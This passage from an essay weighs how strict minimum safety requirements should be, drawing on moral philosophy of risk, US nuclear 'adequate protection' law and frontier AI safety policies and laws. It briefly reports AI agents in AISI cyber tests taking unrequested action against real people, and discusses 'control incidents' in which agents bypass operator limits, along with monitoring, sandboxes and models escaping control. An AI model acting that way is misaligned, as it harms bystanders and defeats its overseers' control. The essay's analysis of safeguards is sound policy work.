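Defining these conditions may also be harder than it looks. Catastrophe can't be measured with an instrument, as noise can. Surgeons cross the boundary of a patient's body every day, and this is acceptable because the patient consents, but consent is a moral idea. The best reply is that the conditions can be imperfect, because they only have to prevent the worst outcomes while people look for something better. Dalrymple has in mind a period of weeks. If people relied on imperfect conditions for decades, the gaps would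 matter much more.

### Rules that people can agree on

People who disagree about what makes life good may still accept the same few rules. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023) propose basing AI safety constraints on such rules. Negative rights protect people from interference, and include the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. Positive rights entitle people to something, such as schooling. Every civilian AI system would have to respect an agreed list of negative rights while pursuing whatever goal its owner gave it. For example, a household robot told to keep the floors clean could not do so by locking the family out.

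Bajgar and Horenovsky say they aren't making a moral argument for human rights. A Catholic, a Confucian and an atheist may forbid murder for different reasons, and a treaty needs only the conclusion they share. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Governments agree less about positive rights, such as the right to a pension, and it makes little sense to require every AI system to provide one.

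Under Bajgar and Horenovsky's proposal, an international convention would list the rights, and courts or a specialised agency would decide what violates them. AI systems would learn to predict those decisions and to drop plans that carried too much risk of a violation. To stop a system from sacrificing a right for the sake of its task, they suggest a penalty of *R*/*p*, where *R* is the greatest reward the system can earn from the task and *p* is the highest acceptable chance of a violation. If *p* is 1%, the penalty is 100*R*, so a plan with a 2% chance of violating a right has an expected penalty of 2*R*, which is more than the system could earn from the task.

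But they describe *p* as the minimum probability with which the system should *respect* the right. If *p* is 99%, the penalty is only about 1.01*R*. A system that could earn *R* by taking a 50% risk of violating the right would expect to lose about half of *R* in penalties, leaving it with a net gain. The formula that matches their description is *R*/(1 − *p*), which again gives 100*R*.

The rules that this approach puts first are simple to state, and criminal law has protected most of the same interests for centuries, but the rules are hard to build into a machine. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave much of the technical work to future researchers, including finding a way to stop a system from manipulating the officials who judge it.

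A rule that every company accepts can prevent more harm than a stricter rule that only some accept. Imagine ten companies whose models do equal harm. If all ten adopt a modest safeguard that prevents 60% of the harm from each model, they prevent 60% of the total. If only five will adopt a stricter one that prevents 90%, they prevent 45%. Agreement also matters because a company may be willing to pay for a safeguard only if its rivals do, since it would otherwise lose customers to them. Current proposals for shared industry rules rely on similar reasoning.

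Companies and governments agree most readily to the requirements that burden them least, so an agreed minimum can end up as a list of what everybody was already doing. Bajgar and Horenovsky worry that negotiators would weaken the protections and that people would rely too heavily on the agreed rights. AI systems might then go up to the limit of what the rights allow, and much of the good the technology could do might never happen.

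Bajgar and Horenovsky are more optimistic about rival states. They argue that even authoritarian governments don't want dangerous AI systems violating people's rights without being told to. This is plausible for malfunctions, but a government that jails its critics may want an AI system to help find them, and it would resist any rule against that. The proposal also excludes military uses, where rival states may have the most to gain from breaking an agreement. Bajgar and Horenovsky admit that a country could simply ignore the rules, and they look for lessons in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which they consider mostly successful.

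A deeper objection is that agreement shows what people will accept, not what matters most. It can leave out anyone who has no say in it. Bajgar and Horenovsky would let the convention add rights for animals, and perhaps for digital minds, only once there is a consensus for them, but if animals' suffering matters, it matters even before governments agree that it does.

A defender can answer that agreement provides a different kind of reason to put a requirement first. Once companies have promised one another to adopt a safeguard, and some have spent money because they trusted the promise, the others would wrong them by backing out. That can justify putting an agreed safeguard ahead of a somewhat more useful one that nobody has agreed to. But this reason depends on what the other companies do. If a company's rivals abandon a safeguard against engineered pandemics, the company no longer owes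 it to them to keep its own, but it still has the same reason to protect the people a pandemic would kill.

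## How strong the priority of a minimum can be

A regulator with a good reason to put its baseline first must still decide how much else developers should give up for it. It could give the baseline lexical priority, weighted priority, or priority up to a threshold, which puts the baseline first only until it reaches a set level. In the formulas below, *b* measures how well an option protects against the accidents the baseline covers, and *o* measures how well it protects against other accidents.

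Lexical priority means choosing A over B if A gives more basic protection (*b*(A) > *b*(B)), or if both give the same basic protection and A gives more of other protection (*b*(A) = *b*(B) and *o*(A) > *o*(B)), so other protection only breaks ties.

Weighted priority selects the option with the highest *w* × *b* + *o*, where *b* is how well the option does on the baseline, *o* is how well it does on everything else, and *w* is greater than 1. Gains on the baseline count *w* times as much as other gains.

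Priority up to a threshold *T* means choosing the option with the higher *b* until *b* reaches *T*, then the one with the highest *b* + *o*. The baseline comes first until it is good enough, and after that it counts the same as anything else.

The developer can afford either the filter, which is in the baseline, or the untried monitor, which isn't. Suppose the filter would cut the yearly chance of one kind of severe accident from 0.010% to 0.009%, and the monitor would cut the chance of another, equally severe kind from 2% to 1%.

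| | Chance of avoiding the baseline accident (*b*) | Chance of avoiding the other accident (*o*) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the filter | 99.991% | 98% |
| Buy the monitor | 99.990% | 99% |

Under lexical priority, the developer must buy the filter, because 99.991 is more than 99.990. Under weighted priority, it should buy the monitor unless *w* is more than 1,000, since the monitor removes a whole percentage point of risk and the filter removes a thousandth of one. Under threshold priority, it should buy the monitor if *T* is 99.99%, which it has already reached, but must buy the filter if *T* is 99.995%, which it has not.

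If 100,000 developers faced this choice, the filters would prevent one accident a year and the monitors would prevent 1,000. The accidents are equally severe, so severity can't justify choosing the filters, and neither can irreversibility if both kinds are equally permanent. A promise to other developers might be some reason to choose the filters, but hardly enough to outweigh 999 more accidents a year. Priority with a threshold leads to the same bad choice as lexical priority if the threshold is too high, so how reasonable it is depends on where the threshold is set.

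Lexical priority is more plausible for a kind of harm than for a list of measures. Lexical utilities sort outcomes into tiers and give each tier lexical priority over those below it. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* discusses using them to think about severe environmental harms, such as catastrophic climate change. But someone who gave this kind of priority to preventing catastrophes would buy the monitor, because if both accidents are catastrophes, they belong in the same tier, and the monitor prevents more of them.

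### The problem of risk

Lexical priority is clear when people know what each act will do, but it is much harder to apply when they know only the chances. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises this problem for absolute moral rules. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and rescuers can stop the skier only by shooting. If the rule is that killing someone who means no harm is always wrong, whatever the benefit, and the rescuers can't tell whether the skier means to cause the avalanche, they need to know how sure of the skier's intent they must be before they may shoot.

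Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to every theory that gives one kind of reason lexical priority over another. Such a theory could forbid any act with even a tiny chance of breaking the rule, but almost every act has some chance of breaking almost any rule. An absolute duty to keep promises would then forbid everything, because any act might break a forgotten promise. Under a similar rule against helping poisoners, an AI developer could never release a model, and a publisher could never sell a chemistry textbook.

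The theory could instead apply the rule only when a breach is certain. Since almost nothing is certain, the rule would then hardly ever apply. A developer that was 99% sure its model would cause a massacre could release it anyway if the benefits were large enough.

One compromise is to set a limit on the chance of a breach. Suppose the rescuers may shoot a skier if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. Two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting either skier, whatever happens on the other slope, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person would then be about 7.8%. Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle that if two independent acts are each right, doing both is right too.

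The reverse happens when a theory gives absolute priority to doing something. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who could help the poor or give $10,000 to each of two struggling artists. The donor believes that a masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief, as long as the chance of producing one is above some limit. Each artist's chance is just below the limit, so neither gift is justified. But the chance that at least one artist succeeds is above the limit, so the donor should make both gifts. A developer with a 1% limit would face the same problem with two safeguards that each had a 0.9% chance of preventing a different catastrophe, because neither would take priority over its other spending but the two together would.

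### Small risks from many developers

The problem gets worse when different people take the risks. Suppose 100 developers each have a 0.1% chance of a severe accident in a year, and the accidents are independent. The chance that none of them has an accident is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one is about 9.5%. Over ten years, that rises to about 63%. To keep the whole industry's yearly chance at 0.1%, each developer would have to reduce its own to about 0.001%.

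If developers must count one another's risks, a developer that has changed nothing can break the rule because a new competitor starts up. If each counts only its own, the total risk has no limit, and a company could double its allowance by splitting in two. Huemer similarly points out that if each jury had to stay within its own limit, one might convict a defendant when it was 95% sure of guilt, while another would need to be 99% sure because it had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent.

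A regulator could set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the developers. This is sensible, but the regulator would have to decide whether a new company gets a share and whether companies that can reduce risk cheaply should do more. Each developer's limit would depend on these decisions, so it is hard to see that limit as an absolute moral line.

The 9.5% figure also assumes that accidents at different developers are independent. If all 100 developers used the same flawed filter, the chance of any accident in a year could be as low as 0.1%, but all 100 accidents would then happen together. The average is one accident every ten years in both cases. A limit on the chance of *any* accident would therefore favour an industry where all developers fail at once, even though simultaneous accidents could be much harder to recover from.

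### Replies in defence of absolute priority

Some defenders apply absolute rules only to what people intend. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is always wrong to harm innocent people intentionally, but it can be right to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of something good. People usually know what they intend, so they should worry less about small chances of breaking such a rule. Huemer replies that a soldier may intend to shoot a man without knowing whether the man is innocent. The doctrine is even less useful for safety requirements, because developers hardly ever intend accidents and a rule against intended harm would not cover most of them.

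Another reply is that the two acts in Huemer's paradox aren't independent. A bomb-disposal officer might make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. In the same way, taking the first risk might make it wrong to take the second. This is plausible for two skiers but not for a long series of acts. If the limit on the risk of punishing an innocent person is 1%, courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 100,000 seem more than careful enough. Yet after a million such convictions they will have punished ten innocent people on average, and the chance of at least one wrongful conviction is over 99.99%. An absolute limit on the whole series would rule out almost any criminal justice system in a large country.

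A defender could instead limit the risk to each person, as Britain's basic safety level for nuclear accidents does. Courts could then convict many people, since no particular innocent person would face a high risk of conviction. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who has two ways to end a war, either of which would save many more lives than it costs. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. A limit of 10% per person would forbid shooting the brother but allow destroying a city, because each resident has only a 10% chance of dying. This objection is especially relevant to AI because the worst accidents could threaten everyone at once, and a limit of one in 10,000 per person would allow a one in 20,000 chance of killing everyone.

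Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, argues that critics have confused several kinds of theory that include moral constraints, and proves formal results about what each kind can and can't do. Other defenders would allow people to ignore extremely small chances. This makes absolute rules less demanding but doesn't solve the problem of the 100 developers. If everyone could ignore chances below 0.2%, each developer could ignore its own 0.1% chance, and nobody would have to address the combined 9.5% chance.

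Huemer prefers to give every reason a finite weight. If people have a reason of weight *W* to prevent an accident that is sure to happen, they have a reason of weight *p* × *W* to remove a chance *p* of it. For example, if preventing a sure accident would be worth $10 billion, removing a 0.1% chance of one would be worth $10 million. Removing that chance at all 100 developers would be worth $1 billion, whether they counted as one company or as 100. The weight can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh the requirement.

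The defenders' replies may show that absolute priority is coherent, but they don't make it attractive for preventing accidents. Every developer imposes some risk, and a useful requirement has to account for how large that risk is.

### Why firm rules can still be useful

A regulator can deny that minimum safety requirements have absolute moral priority and still refuse to make exceptions to them. One reason is that developers have an interest in believing their own case is exceptional, particularly when a release is late or a competitor is ahead. Some company policies raise this worry because they allow the company to lower its safeguards.

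Suppose, with invented figures, that developers consider skipping a safeguard 100 times. Skipping it would do a net $5 million of good in each of two cases and a net $1 million of harm in each of the other 98. If developers could recognise the two good exceptions, a rule that allowed them would be better. But suppose developers who are eager to release judge 20 cases to be exceptional, including the two good ones. Allowing exceptions then does $10 million of good and $18 million of harm, so a rule without exceptions is better by $8 million, even though it wrongly forbids the two good ones. If each good exception were worth $10 million, allowing exceptions would be better by $2 million.

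The case for a firm rule therefore depends on how badly developers judge their own cases and how valuable the rare justified exception would be. An independent body might judge exceptions better than developers would, but it would take time to decide, and developers could mislead it.

Firm rules are also easier to check. An inspector can quickly find out whether a filter is running. To check a developer's claim that some other measure was worth more, the inspector would have to examine the developer's risk estimates, which may be little better than guesses.

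The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, makes a similar argument in its proposal to change its radiation rules. Companies must currently keep doses below fixed limits and also "as low as is reasonably achievable". The NRC wants to remove the second requirement because it considers some of its standards too subjective and open to inconsistent enforcement. It thinks more objective rules would help companies and the public understand the law and make the agency more accountable. The proposal, announced in July (NRC, 2026), would keep the existing dose limits for workers and the public. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), the NRC plans to issue the final rule in February 2027.

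Ease of checking is a reason for a clear limit but not for a strict one, because an inspector can verify a dose of 50 units as easily as a dose of 5. The NRC's proposal also responds to a 2025 presidential order meant to speed up reactor construction, and the agency expects it to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. A clearer rule can also be weaker, as in this case, where companies would no longer have a general duty to reduce doses that are already within the limits.

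### "Adequate protection" in US nuclear law

American nuclear law puts a minimum level of safety ahead of money, but lets regulators weigh costs when deciding whether to require more than that minimum. This approach emerged from a dispute over "backfitting", or changing a plant that already has a licence. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission complained that the existing rule hadn't made the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. Other critics thought the NRC ordered expensive changes too freely. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule that it would generally order a change only if the change made a plant substantially safer and the benefit justified the cost.

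The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the NRC could never consider costs when deciding on such changes. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected this argument in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). It held that the NRC must require whatever is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, regardless of cost. The NRC may also require further improvements, and may use a cost-benefit test to choose them. The court still struck down the 1985 rule because it allowed the NRC to consider costs when deciding what counted as adequate.

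The current rule, *Backfitting* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), follows this division. For example, if a plant needs a stronger pump for adequate protection, the NRC must order it to install one, even if the expense would force the plant to close. If two pumps would both be adequate and the NRC has to choose between them, it may consider which is cheaper. If protection is already adequate without a new pump, the NRC can order one only if it would substantially increase safety and be worth the cost.

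This is priority up to a threshold. Under the court's ruling, the NRC must apply the standard despite any "pleas of poverty". A company also can't build a plant first and then ask for a licence because it has already spent the money. The Supreme Court noted in 1961 that regulators had no authority to consider such an investment. The standard takes priority over cost, but not over every other safety measure. The ruling doesn't require a plant to buy a tiny improvement in one kind of protection when the same money would prevent far more accidents elsewhere.

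Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the rule had to go back to the NRC, but refused to join the court's general statement that costs could never affect what was adequate. He imagined a time of scarce energy when a very expensive safety measure would save a few lives, but could kill more people by causing severe shortages and an economic crisis. The law would then be a "suicide pact". Williams admitted that this was unlikely, but his example is still a good objection to treating cost as morally irrelevant, because spending money on one kind of safety can lead to deaths elsewhere.

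He also explained why the NRC needs to consider cost when it sets requirements above the minimum. Some safety features are cheap to build into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. If the NRC had to treat both reactors alike, it would have to either require the feature in both, even where it wasn't worth the expense, or deny it to the new plant's neighbours.

### What counts as adequate

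The court said that the NRC must decide what "adequate protection" means, but that the term doesn't require zero risk. Since engineers can almost always make a plant a little safer, the NRC needs some reason to stop before the risk reaches zero. The court ruled out cost as that reason. It borrowed a comparison from the Supreme Court, which had observed that few people consider driving or breathing city air unsafe, although both carry some risk. But people accept the risk of driving partly because they need to get to work. The comparison therefore includes a judgement about benefits, even if nobody calculates them.

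The Union of Concerned Scientists returned to court to ask for objective criteria. The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989) held that the NRC didn't have to provide any. The agency could decide case by case, using its engineers' and scientists' judgement, and could presume that a plant that followed its regulations was adequately safe. New information could overturn that presumption.

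The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS's Standard for Nuclear Power Safety* praises an earlier answer from an NRC appeal board, which it interprets as defining safety as compliance with the rules. Taken literally, that definition would make any compliant reactor safe, so engineers could never discover that a rule was too weak. The court's presumption avoids this problem, but it leaves open what the new information would have to show.

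Jamali (2015), a former nuclear safety adviser at the US Department of Energy, calls adequate protection a "subjective but mandatory standard". One of the NRC's numerical safety goals is that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of death from other sources. The NRC also uses benchmarks of one in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core and one in 100,000 a year for a large early release of radiation. But it doesn't define adequate protection by these figures, because estimates of such rare events are very uncertain.

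Even a numerical definition would have to account for how small risks add up. In a country with 100 independent reactors, each exactly at the benchmark for core damage, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 1% in a year and 33% over 40 years. For a large early release, the 40-year figure would be about 4%. Whether that is adequate depends on how the country judges the total risk, which can't be inferred from the benchmark for a single reactor.

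The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the NRC found no scientific support for a dose below which radiation is categorically safe, but still considers its existing dose limits sufficient for adequate protection. So "adequate" can't mean harmless. Martinez, a radiation specialist who supports the proposed change, remarks in the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* that calling something adequate doesn't necessarily make it so.

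The NRC's proposal gives a more informative answer for workers. In 1991 the agency set the dose limit for workers so that their risk of dying from cancer caused by radiation at work would be roughly equal to the risk of death in other industries. It seems fair that nuclear workers should be no worse off than other workers. But the death rate in other industries depends partly on how much employers there were willing to spend on safety, so cost indirectly influenced the NRC's limit.

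An NRC memorandum on the meaning of adequate protection describes a similar difficulty with older plants. If public health requires a new safety feature, the NRC has to justify exempting plants that are already running but not similar plants that are about to open. The memorandum expresses doubt that anyone could do this without considering costs or the need for power.

The case for ignoring cost is therefore stronger when the NRC enforces a standard than when it sets one. A company that says it can't afford to comply has an obvious interest in being believed, and excusing it would give the least protection to people who live near the poorest companies. When the NRC sets the standard, it has to accept some risk, and the public could judge its decision better if it admitted that cost was one of the reasons. In 1985 the NRC wanted roughly this arrangement. It would consider costs when it raised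 the standard but would not excuse plants that failed to meet it. The court found that Congress had not allowed this, but that ruling doesn't settle whether the arrangement is morally right.

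## How minimum safeguards for frontier models are chosen

Frontier AI developers face several baselines at once, whereas in the United States a single agency decides what counts as adequate protection at a nuclear plant. The AI baselines are a mix of laws, government advice and company policies, and the people who wrote them used very different criteria to decide what to require.

### Defences already in wide use

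*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out FAR.AI's minimal standard, which is based on common practice and does not guarantee that a model is secure.

Wide use of a defence mostly affects how much a company can be blamed for not having it. If four companies run the defence on products with millions of users, a fifth can't easily claim that it is impossible or ruinously expensive. But wide use doesn't show how much harm a defence prevents, and by early 2025 companies had made more progress on watermarking than on protecting their models' weights. If the standard is based on common practice, a defence that companies drop to save money would also drop out of the standard, even if it were still as useful as before.

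The *Issue Brief* on security from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives a better reason for some common measures. It calls ordinary precautions such as written security policies and physical protection "foundational", and argues that nobody can assure the safety of advanced AI without protecting the models from theft and misuse. Most software companies already take these precautions, but the argument would hold even if few did, because it depends on what would fail without them.

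### Stronger safeguards for more dangerous models

Many large developers have policies that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Such a policy names a capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the protection the company needs before it goes further with a model that has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also found commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the protection is ready. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), new models had crossed capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by late 2025, and companies had strengthened their protections as a result.

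Requiring the same filter for different models can leave the public with very different risks. Suppose that, without safeguards, one model gives useful help with 1% of dangerous requests and another with 50%. A filter that misses one dangerous request in ten would reduce those rates to 0.1% and 5%. The second model would need a filter that misses only one in 500 to reach 0.1%.

Unlike common practice, this criterion gives a moral reason for a safeguard, because it is based on how severe the harm would be and, for an engineered pandemic, on the fact that nobody could reverse it. It applies even if the necessary filter is expensive and no other company has built one. Its main weakness is that it covers only the hazards on the list. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* names three common groups of catastrophic risk: the weapons above, advanced cyberattacks,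 and harmful actions by AI systems working on their own. A policy limited to these would not cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, so the company would need another rule for that.

A model can also be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next one. In the research stage, OpenAI can't yet rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to do what people intend), so it depends mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what a model can reach. It also trains frontier models without live internet access. Alignment and controls built into the wider system matter more once people use the model for practical work.

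OpenAI tightened these arrangements after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and it now monitors frontier models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

On this approach, the company has to keep the total risk low enough, and a safeguard matters only for how much it contributes to that. No particular safeguard always comes first. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each fail one time in ten, independently. Both then fail together one time in a hundred. Halving either failure rate would reduce this to one in 200, so a company that could improve only one should pick whichever is cheaper to improve. If a single flaw can defeat both, the company should work on that flaw instead.

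In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to go beyond lists of measures and produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about how large the risk is. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration because new abilities appear at each level of capability and make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor.

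A developer that has every measure on a required list may go ahead until somebody finds a problem, but under a safety case it must first show that the risk is acceptable. The safety case is closer to the British nuclear operator's duty, which doesn't end when a plant meets the basic safety levels. It also makes the outcome depend heavily on who judges the argument. OpenAI's decisions may go to its own advisory group, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, and an outsider might reasonably want a judge with less stake in the outcome.

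### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once included an unusual exception to its required safeguards. The 2025 version said that Anthropic might lower them if another developer reached a dangerous capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that the extra risk from its own models would then be small. It would also publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

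Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 5% chance each year of an AI-assisted mass poisoning. If Anthropic then removed its own filters, the chance might rise to 5.2%, because most people who wanted such help would already have it. If the rival had kept its safeguards, removing Anthropic's filters might have raised the chance from almost zero to 5%. The filters would prevent 25 times as much risk in the second case, while costing Anthropic just as much.

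A policy with this exception gives safeguards a weight that depends on how much harm they prevent, so other considerations can outweigh them when that amount falls. The safeguards therefore don't have lexical priority. This position is coherent and resembles Huemer's proposal to give every reason a finite weight. A company that never adjusted its safeguards might lose its customers to the careless rival and leave the public no safer.

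But a risk can be small compared with the rival's without being small in itself. If the poisoning would kill 10,000 people, an extra 0.2% chance amounts to 20 expected deaths a year. Those deaths matter just as much though the rival's model is expected to cause 500. A pharmacist who sells poison to a man who obviously plans to use it can't excuse the sale by saying the man would otherwise have bought it across the road, even if that is certain.

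The argument also works only for dangers that would move from one model to another. A poisoner who has one helpful model may not need a second, but each model that escapes its developer's control is a separate danger. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%, so a rival's carelessness barely reduces the benefit of the second developer's safeguards. An exception limited to misuse would therefore be much easier to defend than one that covered every required safeguard.

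OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 had a similar exception with more conditions. OpenAI would first have to confirm that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and would have to announce any change to its own requirements. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and its safeguards would have to remain more protective than the rival's. The condition about overall risk addresses the worry about small but real increases, as long as OpenAI doesn't decide whether an increase is meaningful by comparing it with the risk from the rival's system.

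Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates the measures that Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it thinks the whole industry should take. It also dropped the earlier commitment to stop training when the required safeguards were not ready. One of Anthropic's reasons was that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

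Under the old policy, Anthropic promised a lot but reserved the right to do less if a rival went ahead. The new policy builds that exception into its structure. Anthropic now promises less, but its promises no longer depend on anyone else. This is clearer, and the measures in the first group have a better claim to be called a minimum. However, if Anthropic put a measure in that group because one company can manage it alone, the reason is practical. Some of the measures left to the industry might prevent more harm. The need for cooperation is a reason to seek it, but it doesn't show that people have a weaker claim to the protection.

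### Computing power and revenue

Several laws cover developers based on size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by having people attack it, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

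California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also defines frontier models by the 10^26 figure. It has the same revenue threshold and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

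As a rule of thumb, training a model takes roughly six calculations per weight for each piece of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion weights and 16 trillion pieces of text therefore needs about 9.6 × 10^24 calculations, which is under the European threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion pieces, it needs about 1.02 × 10^25 and is over the threshold. Nobody would expect the last trillion pieces to turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. Thresholds also differ between jurisdictions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations is over the European threshold but under California's, although it could do the same damage in either place.

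The lines can still be sensible. A health service may invite everyone over 50 for a cancer scan because cancer is more common in older people and the service can't scan everybody. Age only helps the service decide whom to scan, and a 45-year-old who finds a lump needs a doctor just as much as a 55-year-old who finds one.

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI developers. Ten train very large models, five of which are dangerous. Five of the other 990 developers also have dangerous models. If inspectors can examine only ten developers, they will find five dangerous models by choosing the developers with the largest models, but only 0.1 on average by choosing at random. Size is an excellent filter here, but it still misses half the dangerous models, and the developers of those models have the same moral reasons to make them safe as the developers who are inspected.

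OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) made a related case for selective oversight, warning that applying similar standards to far less powerful technology would water down the focus on the most powerful systems. This argument concerns where regulators should spend their attention. A company would be wrong to infer from it that a smaller model needs no safeguards, because a model that regulators don't routinely check can still show signs of danger.

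Computing power is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But it becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities over time. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 4 × 10^25 calculations today would take only 10^25 in two years. Abilities do spread quickly from the leading models to others. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent models whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. AISI also found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, score differently when evaluators let them use more computing power during a test, and a count of training calculations doesn't include that additional computing.

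Under the European law, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one. The threshold is therefore a presumption. American courts similarly let the nuclear regulator presume that a plant is adequately safe if it follows the regulator's rules.

Revenue is a weaker sign of danger. It is somewhat related to the number of users, but the best reason for using it is the cost of compliance. If publishing and updating a framework costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million. Exempting the smaller company may be fair and may preserve competition, but it doesn't make the company's model any safer. A developer that gives away a powerful model may earn very little, and it can't take the model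 back once people have copied it.

The state laws also leave much of the content to the companies. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and follow it, but doesn't list the filters or monitors the developer must use. Size determines who has to write a framework, but the moral basis for the safeguards depends on what the developer puts in it, which in practice is usually the hazard criterion again.

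### Measures that governments call urgent

In October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), set out the new practices and controls that AISI considered most urgently needed. AISI reasoned that AI had improved faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing the models. It did not want to make the practices mandatory. It hoped to work them out with developers and others, and thought that they could later inform formal standards.

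Urgency depends on how much is lost by waiting, which is different from importance. Suppose a developer can install one safeguard this year and another next year. Safeguard A would prevent 10 units of harm whenever it is installed. Safeguard B would prevent 6 if installed this year but only 1 if installed next year, because the developer would have to rebuild a finished system around it. Installing B first prevents 16 units in total, while installing A first prevents 11, so B should go first even though it is less important. But if the developer can only ever install one safeguard, it should choose A, because A prevents more harm.

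Urgency is a reason to start a practice soon. When two practices can't both be done, urgency is a reason to put one first only if the harm from delaying it is large enough or the chance to do it won't come again.

Monitoring may be a safeguard that developers need to put in place early. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Many monitoring techniques are new, and people don't understand their limits well. AISI also thinks that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. If developers train a generation of models whose reasoning nobody can follow, and then use them to build the next generation, it may be too late to start monitoring.

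During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by October the institute had made the changes and could restart most of its testing. The changes had priority over the tests in a strong sense, since AISI gave up some useful research until they were in place. It could justify this because tests meant to protect people had put some of them at risk.

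American agencies followed within days. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices cover five stages, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. They address what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant steps that nobody told it to take and that bypass its operator's limits.

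The list is in chronological order, but some of its items also depend on one another. A company can't shut down an agent's unwanted activity if its monitors never detect it, and the agencies ask companies to check and secure the monitors as well as run them. Another practice is to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. Notifying the government is much simpler, since it may take only a phone call. It matters because people whose systems an agent has attacked may need a warning to protect themselves.

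Baselines based on past incidents address dangers that people have seen happen, but they can neglect dangers that haven't happened yet. When an agent breaks into a website, it leaves a record and embarrasses its developer, so rule-makers learn from it. An engineered pandemic may not be preceded by smaller incidents they could learn from, so a list based only on past incidents would leave it out.

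A government's general advice can be firmer than its technical list. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that on the day AISI published its post, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told companies not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks, and said the government would legislate wherever necessary. His advice puts control ahead of release, whatever the commercial cost. What it requires is unclear until someone defines "adequately", though American nuclear law has worked for decades without a precise definition of adequacy.

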